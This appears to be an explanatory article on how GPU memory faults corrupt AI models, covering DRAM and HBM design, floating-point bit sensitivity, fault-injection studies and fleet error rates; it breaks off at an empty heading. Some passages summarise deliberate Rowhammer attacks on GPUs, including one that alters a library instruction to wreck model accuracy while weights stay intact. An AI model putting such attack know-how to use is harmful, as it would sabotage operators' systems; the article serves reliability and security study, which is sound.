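# GPU memory faults and AI models: whether corrupted memory can ruin accuracy or integrity

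## How a GPU stores a model and how its memory fails

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and most large AI models now run on GPUs. GPU memory holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, along with the other data the calculation needs. A bit flip occurs when a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0, although no program has written to that place in memory. Bit flips happen by accident in any large collection of computers, and since 2025 researchers have also caused them on purpose in GPU memory. How much a flip harms a model depends on where it occurs, how long the wrong value stays there and whether the hardware detects the error.

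### Cells, rows and refresh

GPU memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the same basic technology as a laptop's main memory. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, which is accessed through a transistor that works as a switch. In the simplest arrangement, a full capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The charge leaks away, so it must be constantly restored.

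The cells lie in a grid of rows, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read data, the memory controller (the part of the GPU that sends commands to the memory) has to open a whole row. This connects each capacitor in the row to a wire, where an amplifier detects whether the capacitor was full or empty. The results go into a row buffer, and the same amplifiers recharge the cells. The controller reads or writes the portion it needs, and it must close the row before opening another in the same bank.

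*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes this layout for NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card used in much of the research on deliberate bit flips. Each bank has 16,000 to 32,000 rows, and each row holds 1 to 2 kilobytes, or roughly 500 to 1,000 16-bit weights. Row openings in the same bank must be at least about 45 nanoseconds apart.

Refresh recharges rows without sending their contents anywhere. The controller issues a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command covers a few rows, and successive commands cover the whole memory. According to *GPUThor* (2026), a later study of the same family of cards, no row in this type of memory should go longer than 32 milliseconds between refreshes. Lin and colleagues measured about 22 milliseconds on the A6000. Refresh can't correct a bit that has already flipped. Once a capacitor has lost so much charge that the amplifier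 reads it as empty, refresh writes it back as empty, and the wrong value stays until a program writes to the cell again.

### GDDR and HBM

GPUs use two kinds of DRAM. GDDR (graphics double data rate) chips lie flat on the circuit board around the processor, on consumer cards such as the RTX 3080 and workstation cards such as the A6000. High bandwidth memory (HBM), found only on data-centre cards such as the A100 and H100, is a stack of DRAM dies. *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a stack as four or eight dies on top of a buffer die, connected vertically through the silicon. A silicon interposer, a thin slab of wiring, joins the stack to the processor inside one package, as the cloud company Crusoe explains in *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*. HBM is faster than ordinary memory. One stack of HBM2,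 the second generation, moves about 256 gigabytes a second, about ten times as much as a channel of DDR4.

Inside each die, cells, rows and banks work much as they do in GDDR, but stacking adds new ways to fail. A vertical connection can break and spoil a whole column of cells, and heat escapes less easily from the bottom of the stack. Wu and colleagues studied error logs from over 60,000 HBM2 stacks and found the lower half of a stack about 20% more prone to errors than the upper half. They suspect heat is the cause but did not establish this. HBM2 is also older than the memory on most current data-centre cards.

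### What the memory holds while a model runs

A model with eight billion weights in a 16-bit format fills 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and makes one pass through its weights for each new token it produces. It stores the results it computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. For Qwen3-8B, an open model of about that size, 16 tokens take up about 2.25 megabytes of cache. Training needs even more memory because the optimizer, which adjusts the weights, keeps a running record for each weight.

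GPU memory also stores program instructions and page tables, which list the physical memory that a program's addresses refer to. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA cards keep a separate set of page tables for each process, stored next to the data.

| Data in GPU memory | How long a wrong bit lasts |
|---|---|
| Activations (intermediate results) | One pass, although a wrong token that comes out of it stays in the text |
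| Cache of earlier tokens | One conversation, or far longer if many requests share the copy |
| Weights of a model in use | Until the operator reloads the model |
| Weights and optimizer state in training | Carried into later steps and into saved checkpoints |
| Page tables and program code | Until the system rewrites them, typically when the process restarts |

Many services put the same instructions, the system prompt, before every user's request. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, computes the cache for that shared opening once and lets every request read the same physical copy. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped one bit in such a copy and then sent 100 requests through it, in 240 runs on two models. The share of altered answers was as high at the end as at the beginning, and the damaged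 block never left the cache. vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused longest, so a popular system prompt can keep its block for as long as the service stays busy. In a separate test, answers to requests with a different opening were unchanged in all 120 trials. A flipped weight, however, can affect any request, because every request passes through the weights.

The two researchers flipped these bits in software. They say that no one has yet demonstrated hitting a chosen shared block by physical means, so their figures measure what would follow from a hit, not how likely one is. Their follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), reports that the error also spreads into memory that no fault has touched, because a new request computes its own part of the cache from the damaged block.

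During training, a brief memory error can have lasting effects. Each step reads the weights, calculates changes to them and writes them back, so a wrong value affects later ones. These disturbances can accumulate over billions of updates, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in language-model training. The training program also periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and optimizer state that it can restart from after a crash. Reloading the weights fixes a flipped weight in a model that is only answering questions, but reloading a training checkpoint saved after the flip may restore the damage, because the checkpoint includes the flip's effects.

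### Why bits flip

Particle strikes are the best-known cause of memory corruption. Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits the silicon can release enough charge to change what a memory cell holds. NVIDIA tested sample GPUs in a neutron beam at the ISIS Neutron and Muon Source, a British laboratory. According to the laboratory, DRAM is the most sensitive part of the GPU and the largest by area. Beam tests show what radiation can do, but they are weaker evidence about what usually goes wrong in a machine room. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) regard cosmic radiation as a rare cause and charge leaking to a neighbouring cell as a likelier one.

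Some cells are weaker than others because of small differences left by manufacturing, and electrical stress wears cells down over the years. How long a cell can hold its charge may also change unpredictably, so a cell can pass the factory's tests and then, months later, start to lose its charge before the next refresh.

The third cause is disturbance from neighbouring rows. Repeatedly opening a row drains a little charge from cells in nearby rows, and if the row is opened enough times between two refreshes, some of those cells flip. Heavy use can cause these flips by accident, and causing them deliberately is called Rowhammer.

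Engineers also classify faults by whether they persist. A transient fault doesn't damage the cell, so the cell will hold the correct value once it is rewritten. Until then, the wrong value can stay in memory, even for weeks. A permanent fault is a hardware defect, such as a cell stuck at 1 whatever a program writes to it. An intermittent fault comes and goes. Rowhammer flips don't fit these categories well, because rewriting the cell corrects the value, but the same cell tends to flip again if the same pattern of memory accesses is repeated.

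Distinguishing transient errors from lasting ones takes some care. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reported in 2021 that its beam tests produced unexpected intermittent errors as well as transient ones. The researchers traced the intermittent errors to cells that the beam had damaged, and had to filter them out. In the field, lasting faults cause most of the logged errors. Wu and colleagues counted 466 million corrected errors from only 10,817 cells, an average of about 43,000 per cell, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the number of faults. Oles and colleagues saw similar clustering on Summit, an American supercomputer with nearly 28,000 GPUs. Among GPUs that had more than one double-bit error (two flips in the same memory word), the median gap between consecutive double-bit errors was only 20 hours, which suggests that some chips are more prone to them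 than others.

### Four outcomes of a fault

An error is a value that reads back differently from what a program stored, and a fault is the underlying cause. A fault does not always cause an error. For example, if a memory cell is stuck at 1 and a program writes a 1 to it, the program reads back the correct value.

The hardware may repair a memory error when one occurs. Most data-centre GPUs use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the memory controller detect changes in the data. On Summit's GPUs, ECC corrects a single flipped bit as the GPU reads the word containing it, so the program receives the correct number. NVIDIA lists the same correction for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations.

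That code can detect two flipped bits in one word but can't repair them. This is a detected uncorrectable error, and on Summit it always ended the job. On newer cards, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the driver terminates the affected application, keeps the bad data from spreading and marks the faulty page of memory as unusable, while other applications keep running. (NVIDIA calls the error "uncontained" when this fails.) The model's owner loses time and perhaps some work, but the error produces no wrong answer.

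The last outcome is silent data corruption, in which the system uses a wrong value and reports nothing. In one of the trials with the shared cache, a model writing about a display of atoms gave "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen" as example names where the undamaged run had "Hydrogen" and "Helium". Nothing crashed and no log recorded an error. Silent corruption can also begin in the GPU's arithmetic circuits, which a code that protects memory does not cover.

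*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping training runs going through hardware errors, observes that silent corruption and an error with no effect look the same to a user. Telling them apart requires a comparison with an error-free run.

### Accuracy and integrity

The oxygen answer was good, even though something had changed the model's working data without its owner's knowledge. It therefore helps to distinguish accuracy, which is how often the model is right, from integrity, which is whether the running model is the one its owner loaded.

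The follow-up by Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much the rate of changed answers can differ from the loss in accuracy. They flipped one bit at a time, at 30 random positions, in the shared cache of Qwen3-8B and looked at questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. On programming problems, the flip changed 13% of the answers, but only 2.3% of those changes turned a correct program into a faulty one. The 2.3% figure is based on 20 spoiled answers to four problems, and its margin of error runs from zero to about 6%. On trivia questions, the flip changed only about 0.5% of the answers, but 59% of those changes made the answer wrong. In both cases the model lost about 0.3% of its correct answers, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss.

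A changed answer also doesn't prove that the memory is damaged. Grouping the requests into different batches changed 11% of the programming answers without any bit flips, because small rounding differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model chooses.

An accuracy test may also miss a model's failure to follow instructions. The system prompt in these experiments told the model to refuse medical questions. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model answered at least one request with the required refusal but then made a medical claim anyway, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. Only two of the test requests produced this failure, and an operator who tested the model on code and trivia would not have seen it.

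Accuracy can also fall when the usual integrity checks find nothing wrong. In the simplest case, there is no fault, but users start asking about things the training data did not cover, and the unaltered model gets more answers wrong. An attacker can also cause such a drop. In 2026, Lin and colleagues used bit flips to gain write access to GPU memory, then altered a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. The accuracy of models that relied on the library fell from as much as 80% to zero. The attack changed the running system but left every weight correct, so comparing the weights with the original file would have revealed nothing wrong.

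## What one flipped bit does to a number and to a network

Most bits in a weight can flip with little effect. In the 16-bit formats that most open language models use, one bit causes nearly all the damage, because flipping it can make an ordinary weight tens of thousands of times larger, or far more. This happens because of how computers write fractions.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Models usually store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent sets its scale as a power of two, and the mantissa holds the digits after a leading 1:

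value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − bias) × 1.mantissa

The bias is a fixed offset. It lets the stored exponent, which is never negative, stand for small numbers as well as large ones.

FP16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, with a bias of 15. It stores 0.5 as 2^(14 − 15) × 1.0, so the exponent field contains 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit turns 0.5 into about 0.5005. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 01110 to 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2^15, or 32,768.

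BF16 also has 16 bits but uses eight of them for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. Its range is as wide as that of FP32, the 32-bit format, which helps in training but makes a flip in the top exponent bit far worse. Such a flip turns the same 0.5 into 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | 0.5 after a flip in the top exponent bit | 0.5 after a flip in the lowest mantissa bit |
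|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.50000006 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.5039 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 1, 4, 3 | 128 | 0.5625 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each kind of flip can change a number. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its magnitude, and a sign flip by exactly twice its magnitude. An exponent flip can cause a much larger error, because flipping a bit worth *k* in the exponent field multiplies or divides the number by 2^*k*. The top exponent bit is worth 16 in FP16 and 128 in BF16, so the factors are 65,536 and about 3.4 × 10^38.

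### Why the direction of the flip matters

An FP16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has an exponent field of 15 or less, so its top exponent bit is 0. That bit is also 0 in BF16 and FP32 numbers smaller than 2 in magnitude. Trained weights are nearly always this small, and many in language models are only a few hundredths. Flipping the top exponent bit to 1 in an FP16 weight of 0.02 changes the weight to about 1,311.

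Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 number from 1 to 0 makes the number smaller. Only numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more have a 1 in that bit. For example, 8 becomes about 0.0001. If the number is a weight, the network loses almost all of that weight's contribution, and the error is no bigger than the weight itself.

The other exponent bits are less dangerous because, as long as the top exponent bit stays 0, the number stays below 2 whichever other bit flips. A flip in the second-highest exponent bit can raise an FP16 weight 256-fold, from 0.005 to 1.28, but the network's arithmetic can still handle a number of that size.

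Weights between 1 and 2 are a special case. A flip in the top exponent bit sets all their exponent bits to one, a pattern that floating-point formats reserve for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. A weight of 1 becomes infinity, and a weight of 1.5 becomes NaN.

### Integer weights and their scale factors

Quantisation shrinks a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, often as integers. INT8 uses whole numbers from −128 to 127 and multiplies them by a scale factor to recover the approximate weights. Flipping the top bit changes the stored number by 128, about half the range, and flipping any other bit changes it by less. With a scale factor of 0.001, flipping the top bit turns a stored 50 into −78, so the weight changes from 0.050 to −0.078. That is a large error for one weight, but the new value can't overwhelm the rest of the layer.

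The scale factors are usually floating-point numbers, and a flip in one affects every weight that shares it. But scale factors take up little memory. If each group of 128 INT8 weights has one FP16 scale factor, only 1 bit in 1,040 is the top exponent bit of a scale factor. In a model stored entirely in FP16, 1 bit in 16 is a top exponent bit.

Quantised models may also keep some other parts in FP16 or BF16. *SBFA* (2025), a study that searched for the most harmful bits, tested INT8 models with and without access to these parts. In Qwen3-4B, it found 15 bits in the BF16 version that could each push accuracy on one test below a critical level, and only 3 in the INT8 version. A disastrous flip is therefore rarer in INT8 but still possible.

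### From one weight to the whole network

A layer computes each output by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products. If a weight *w* becomes *w′*, the output changes by (*w′* − *w*) times the input it multiplies. Suppose the inputs and outputs of a layer are normally around 1, and one weight jumps from 0.02 to 1,311. Only one of the layer's outputs goes wrong, but it is more than a thousand times too large. The next layer uses that output in every one of its sums, so the error reaches all of its outputs.

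The effect on the network then depends on the functions between the sums. Language models use softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1, to decide how much each earlier token counts. If one score is enormous, its share is almost 1. The function is then saturated, meaning that ordinary differences between the other scores no longer affect the result.

The numbers can also overflow. FP16 can't hold anything above 65,504, so if an inflated value is multiplied again, the result may be infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN, and so does multiplying infinity by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so within a few more layers, every value the model computes for that token can become NaN.

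Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers (small working stores) of an A100 GPU while it ran language models. In one run they traced, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37. The next instructions multiplied that value and added it to others, and the model finished with a wrong output and no error message.

Normalisation layers rescale the numbers that represent each token to a standard size, which limits a corrupted number but also spreads the damage to the correct ones. Suppose a token is represented by 4,096 numbers, all around 1 except for one that has become 1,311. A common form of normalisation divides them all by their root mean square, here about 20.5. The outlier shrinks to 64, which is much less dangerous, but the 4,095 correct numbers shrink to about 0.05, so the next layer receives almost all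 the useful information at about a twentieth of its usual size.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have residual connections, which add the output of each block of layers to a running total. Ko and colleagues argue that these connections preserve an outlier from block to block while attention spreads it to other tokens. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, instead credit residual connections and activation functions with correcting errors from early blocks before they reach the output. Both accounts could be true of different flips, because a modest error can fade among thousands of correct numbers but an error of 10^37 can't. Neither team removed the residual connections to test its explanation.

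Clipping, which caps a layer's outputs, contains outliers much more reliably. The best measurements of this come from image models.

### Terminal Brain Damage

By the late 2010s, researchers knew that they could delete many of a neural network's weights, or add slight noise to them, with little loss of accuracy. Hong, Frigo and colleagues asked in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) whether this tolerance extended to single flipped bits.

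One study simulated bit flips in 19 image-classification models with FP32 weights. The smallest model, which recognised handwritten digits, had 21,840 weights, and the largest, VGG16, had 138 million. A weight counted as vulnerable if flipping just one of its 32 bits could cut the model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

The study tested every bit of every weight in the eight digit-recognition models. Doing the same for the larger models would have taken too long (about 942 days for VGG16 alone), so it tested fewer bits. For the models that classify small colour photographs, it tested only the exponent bits. For five models that classify ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it flipped only the top exponent bit in 20,000 randomly chosen weights per model.

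Between 40% and 99% of a model's weights were vulnerable, and in most models close to half were. The direction of the flips mattered, as expected from the arithmetic. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues report direction, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1.

The vulnerable share is usually about half because most of these models use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. A negative weight that becomes enormous tends to produce an enormous negative output, which ReLU sets to zero. Training a digit model with PReLU, a variant that lets negative values through, raised the vulnerable share from 50% to 99%. ReLU6, which also caps values at 6, reduced it from 47% to 3% in AlexNet, an older image model. Batch normalisation, which standardises values across a batch of images, made almost no difference.

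These results mean that about half of the weights contain at least one dangerous bit, not that half of all flips ruin a model. A random flip usually hits a harmless bit. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable. Hong and colleagues divided that share by the 32 bits in each weight and estimated that a random flip has at least a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. With the same share of vulnerable weights, a 16-bit format would double this estimate to 2.6%, because each weight has half as many bits.

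These were simulations on models that are now small and old. In 2025, Lin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit on a real GPU and cut the accuracy of five image models by 56% to 80%. Language models needed separate tests because they don't use ReLU6 and because a wrong token becomes part of the text they use to compute the next one.

### Random flips in language models

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran more than 13 million random tests on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They assumed that ECC would repair single flips in memory, so their memory faults were two random flips in the same weight. Their computation faults flipped one or two bits of a layer's output. Across all tasks and fault types, performance fell by an average of 2.28% of its normal level, and the worst case was 13.09%. Memory faults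 did more harm than computation faults.

Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in three FP16 models with roughly four to nine billion weights, and tested them on 13 tasks. The losses were small on average. The largest was on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where flipping a bit in a weight reduced the average score from 42.4% to 37.4%. The largest loss on multiple-choice questions was a little over four percentage points and came from a computation fault.

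A flipped weight does more harm in long answers than a fault in one calculation, because the flipped weight stays in place. When Huang and colleagues introduced the faults while the model was reading the prompt, HumanEval accuracy averaged 40.2% with the calculation fault and 38.2% with the flipped weight.

The averages combine bit positions that have very different effects. Huang and colleagues repeated one test with the flip fixed at each position in turn. Phi-3.5-mini normally answers 84.0% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test correctly. With a flip in the top exponent bit of an intermediate result, accuracy fell to 62.8%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. With a flip in any other bit, accuracy stayed at 80% or higher.

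The top exponent bit can account for practically all of the average damage from a random flip. Flipping that bit caused a 21-point loss on this test, and a random flip has a 1-in-16 chance of hitting it, so it contributes about 1.3 points to the average loss. Huang and colleagues also measured a 1.3-point loss when they chose the position at random.

Chai and colleagues found the same peak using a different method. Flips in the lower bits of a register caused wrong outputs in fewer than 1% of runs, but flips in the top exponent bit did so in up to 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. Flips in the adjacent sign bit did far less harm. Any changed token counted as a wrong output, even if the answer was still correct.

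### Sensitive formats and layers

Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient number format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Arithmetic supports placing BF16 below FP32, because both have the same number of exponent bits, but a random flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in a 16-bit number as in a 32-bit one. BF16 is nevertheless a standard format for training and running language models.

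The evidence on which layers are most sensitive is less consistent. Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last three or four blocks did the most harm, probably because few layers were left to correct them. But the difference was small. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 81.3% to 82.2% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and 80.2% to 80.4% with a fault in the last three. Chai and colleagues found no such pattern. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first layer was by far the most sensitive, with an error rate of nearly 30%, while in Qwen3-0.6B a middle layer was the most sensitive.

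These layer tests changed temporary results rather than stored weights, so they may understate the harm from faults in early layers. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which flipping one random exponent bit in a weight in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced the model's accuracy to 6%.

The damage depends partly on which part of the model a fault hits. In the last block of Phi-3.5-mini, faults in the matrix that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one cut BoolQ accuracy to 76.8%, the lowest of any part. The matrix that expands the list was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues suggest that compression concentrates an error while expansion dilutes it. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, was the most vulnerable part of every model they tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18%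 of disturbances in that layer changed the output, compared with about 3% to 6% in the attention and feed-forward layers and usually under 2% in the normalisation layers.

A flipped bit in the cache of earlier tokens does less damage than one in the weights. It lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, although one layer of Phi-3.5-mini was much more sensitive. Accuracy fell to 73.3% when the fault was in layer 9, but only to 82.5% when it was in layer 8.

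Two studies differ on whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate flipped bits better than ordinary models. These models send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so a token might avoid most flipped weights. Huang and colleagues found that a flipped weight lowered ARC scores by 0.7 points in the mixture-of-experts version of Phi and by 1.4 points in the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues tested a different pair of models and found the mixture-of-experts model more fragile on multiple-choice questions and sturdier only when writing longer text, so the advantage may depend on the model. Both groups point to the same weakness in the design, which is that an error can change which experts receive a token.

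### Quiet and obvious damage

The worst flips are easy to notice. *Maximal Brain Damage* describes a chosen exponent flip that made a single weight infinite or NaN in one expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's accuracy fell to zero and it produced gibberish in several languages, even though only about 4% of tokens passed through that expert. In a 50-token prompt, that would be about two tokens on average. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones, which may explain how so few tokens ruined the whole text. Some other flips in the *SBFA* tests stopped the program with a numerical error, which is at least as easy to notice.

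Most flips that change the text have milder effects. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested all 16 bit positions of BF16 values in the shared cache, in 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B. They compared each answer with the undamaged one using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical texts a score of 1. The average score was at least 0.93 at every position except the top exponent bit. Word-for-word overlap was lower, at least 0.71 on a separate scale with a maximum of 1. The wording had changed, but the answers still looked like reasonable responses to the same question.

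High similarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since changing one digit can make a calculation wrong and leave the rest of the text intact. Conversely, Sun and colleagues found that accuracy scores could look good even when the quality of the generated text had clearly declined. Huang and colleagues found that faults sometimes made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese. A user would notice this immediately, but a test that only extracts the final answer might not detect it.

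Crashes are common when a fault hits the processor. In experiments by Chai and colleagues, one random fault crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and crashes were a large part of those cases. Most crashes happened because the flip corrupted a memory address or another value that controls the program. A weight is only a number to multiply by, so a flip in a weight is much less likely to stop the program, and the crash rate from these experiments shouldn't be applied to stored models.

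### How likely a single random flip is to matter

A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. Ko and colleagues flipped only top exponent bits in Llama 3.2 1B. At about 1.5 flips per trial, the model did little better than guessing in 10 of 100 trials. At a tenth of that rate, this happened in 1 trial of 100. Both results imply that about 7% of flips in the top exponent bit ruined the model, or roughly one in 240 of all random flips. This estimate rests on only 11 failures, and nearly all the bits at risk belonged to the model's 156 billion or so intermediate results rather than its one billion weights. The rate for flipped weights could well be higher.

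Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini's average score over 13 tasks was 65.5% undamaged, 64.0% with one random flip in a weight and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight. If the top exponent bit accounts for nearly all of the loss from one flip, as it did on BoolQ, then a flip in that bit lowers the score by about 25 points on average, and a flip in any other bit barely changes it. A single flip would therefore rarely cause the average loss of 1.5 points. Usually it would have no noticeable effect, and occasionally it would make the model much worse.

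Across these experiments, the chance that a random flip in a 16-bit language model does serious damage is between 0.4% and 6%. The range is wide because the researchers tested different models and serious damage can mean anything from a clear drop in accuracy to complete failure. The chance should be lower for INT8 models, but none of these experiments gives a comparable figure.

Model size affects the total risk as well as the risk per flip. Ko and colleagues conclude that language models fail at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than the image model ResNet-50 does. But they set the same error rate for every bit, and a language model has many more bits. At one error per billion bits, the weights of ResNet-50 would have 0.4 flips on average and those of Llama 3.1 8B about 128, so size explains at least part of the difference. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family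 they tested was less likely to fail after a single fault. However, their largest model had only 3.2 billion weights, and a larger model also occupies more memory in which flips can occur.

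## Accidental corruption in working GPU fleets

Most field data on GPU errors comes from supercomputer centres, which log memory errors for each GPU, and AI companies, which run larger fleets but mostly report what interrupted their training runs. Both can count the errors that ECC corrects or detects, but they can count a silent error only if something else reveals it. The errors most likely to harm a model unnoticed therefore have the least certain rates.

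### Corrected memory errors

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, collected ECC logs from the American supercomputers Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter. Together, the machines had 10,693 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs, nearly all A100s. The logs cover 67.77 million GPU-hours between December 2022 and January 2025.

ECC corrected an average of 0.53 single-bit errors per GPU per day on Delta and 2.83 on Perlmutter. Polaris did not record corrected errors. On both Delta and Perlmutter, however, about 95% of the GPUs logged no corrected errors, and a few days accounted for much of the total. Delta logged 112,656 errors on 14 August 2023, about 65% of its count for 388 days. Perlmutter logged 1.4 million on a single day that month, a fifth of its total.

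Most of the affected GPUs had errors for only one to three weeks, and none had them all year. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise against watching only the GPUs with the worst history. Corrected errors are still a useful warning, because 29 of the 35 Perlmutter GPUs with double-bit errors also had single-bit errors, usually on the same day.

Errors were only weakly correlated with temperature (at most 0.19 on any of the machines), although all three machines use liquid cooling and their average GPU temperatures differed by less than ten degrees. Delta's count includes 400 A40 cards, which use GDDR memory, but the logs don't show which GPUs these were, so the study can't be used to calculate an error rate for GDDR.

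### Errors that ECC detects but cannot repair

Polaris had 44 separate double-bit error events and Delta had two, which makes the rate per GPU-hour about 11 times higher on Polaris. The number of events is a better measure of the harm than the number of errors, because a double-bit error stops the program whether the GPU finds one or thousands. Polaris logged 0.069 errors per GPU per day and Delta 0.000027, a difference of more than 2,500 times, but 39,144 of the 39,837 errors on Polaris happened on one day.

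Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, compared 895 days of logs from 448 A100 GPUs on Delta, each with 40 gigabytes of memory, with 146 days of logs from 608 newer H100s, each with 96 gigabytes. The A100s had one uncorrectable memory error per 283,271 GPU-hours, or about 32 years of running a single GPU. The H100s had one per 88,768 GPU-hours, or about ten years. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory, since the H100s' average time between errors was only 24% shorter per gigabyte.

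These rates are based on only 34 events for the A100 and 24 for the H100. NVIDIA's driver treats both double-bit errors and repeated single-bit errors at the same address as uncorrectable. The repeated single-bit errors made up 33 of the 34 A100 events but only 7 of the 24 H100 events. The H100s therefore had 17 double-bit errors in 2.1 million GPU-hours, while the A100s had one in 9.6 million. One event is too few to support a ratio, but the factor of 3.2 between the published rates may understate the difference in double-bit error rates.

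A few bad GPUs may also have raised the H100 figure. Attempts to replace a faulty memory row failed eight times on the H100s, which Cui and colleagues attribute to a lack of spare rows. All of these failures happened early in the machines' service, and the centre replaced two H100s because of memory errors and failed repairs.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) gives a comparable figure from AI training. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions and attributed 72 of them to HBM. If all the GPUs ran throughout, that is one HBM interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours. At Delta's H100 rate, there would have been about 240 errors. Meta counted only errors that interrupted the run, which may explain part of the gap. Some memory faults may also be in its larger category of 148 "faulty GPU" interruptions.

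ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recorded 188 GPU memory errors in 778,135 training jobs over three months (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). These errors made up 0.3% of all incidents, compared with 11% from overloaded CPUs. The paper doesn't report GPU-hours alongside these counts, so they can't be converted to a rate per GPU-hour.

On Delta's H100s, NVIDIA's recovery features limited the damage from 92% of uncorrectable errors, so the GPU could keep working, but the user's job usually still failed. After one double-bit error, the affected computer was out of service for 19 hours.

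### Silent errors that operators noticed

Meta attributed 6 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days for the whole cluster, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, lists silent data corruption among the problems that appeared at the scale of their training. Google estimated that an event occurred every week or two. It trained the models on its own TPUs, not GPUs, and did not give the number of chips with the estimate.

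A third figure comes from the software company ZenML's summary of a Meta article. According to the summary, about one device in a thousand now has a fault that silently corrupts data, compared with one in a million for errors from cosmic rays. The summary gives no time period, so this share of devices can't be converted into an hourly rate. If that share held in a cluster the size of the Llama 3 one, about 16 GPUs would be faulty.

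| Kind of error | Where | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Delta, A100 and A40 | 0.53 errors per GPU per day | Zhu and colleagues |
| Corrected | Perlmutter, A100 | 2.83 errors per GPU per day | Zhu and colleagues |
| Uncorrectable | Polaris, A100 | One event per 333,000 GPU-hours | Calculated from Zhu and colleagues |
| Uncorrectable | Perlmutter, A100 | One event per 595,000 GPU-hours | Calculated from Zhu and colleagues |
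| Uncorrectable | Delta, A100 | One event per 283,271 GPU-hours | Cui and colleagues |
| Uncorrectable | Delta, H100 | One event per 88,768 GPU-hours | Cui and colleagues |
| HBM fault that stopped training | Llama 3 run, H100 | One interruption per 295,000 GPU-hours | Calculated from Meta's report |
| Silent, later noticed | Llama 3 run, H100 | One interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours | Calculated from Meta's report |
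| Silent, later noticed | Gemini training, TPU | One event every one to two weeks | Google's estimate |

The rates of silent errors are minimums because they count only errors that eventually disrupted something. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty matrix multiplications, argues that reported incidents understate the damage. It cites evidence that a permanent GPU fault can distort a model's weights without producing a NaN, an infinity or any visible change in the training loss (the model's error on its training data).

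### Stored bits and faulty arithmetic

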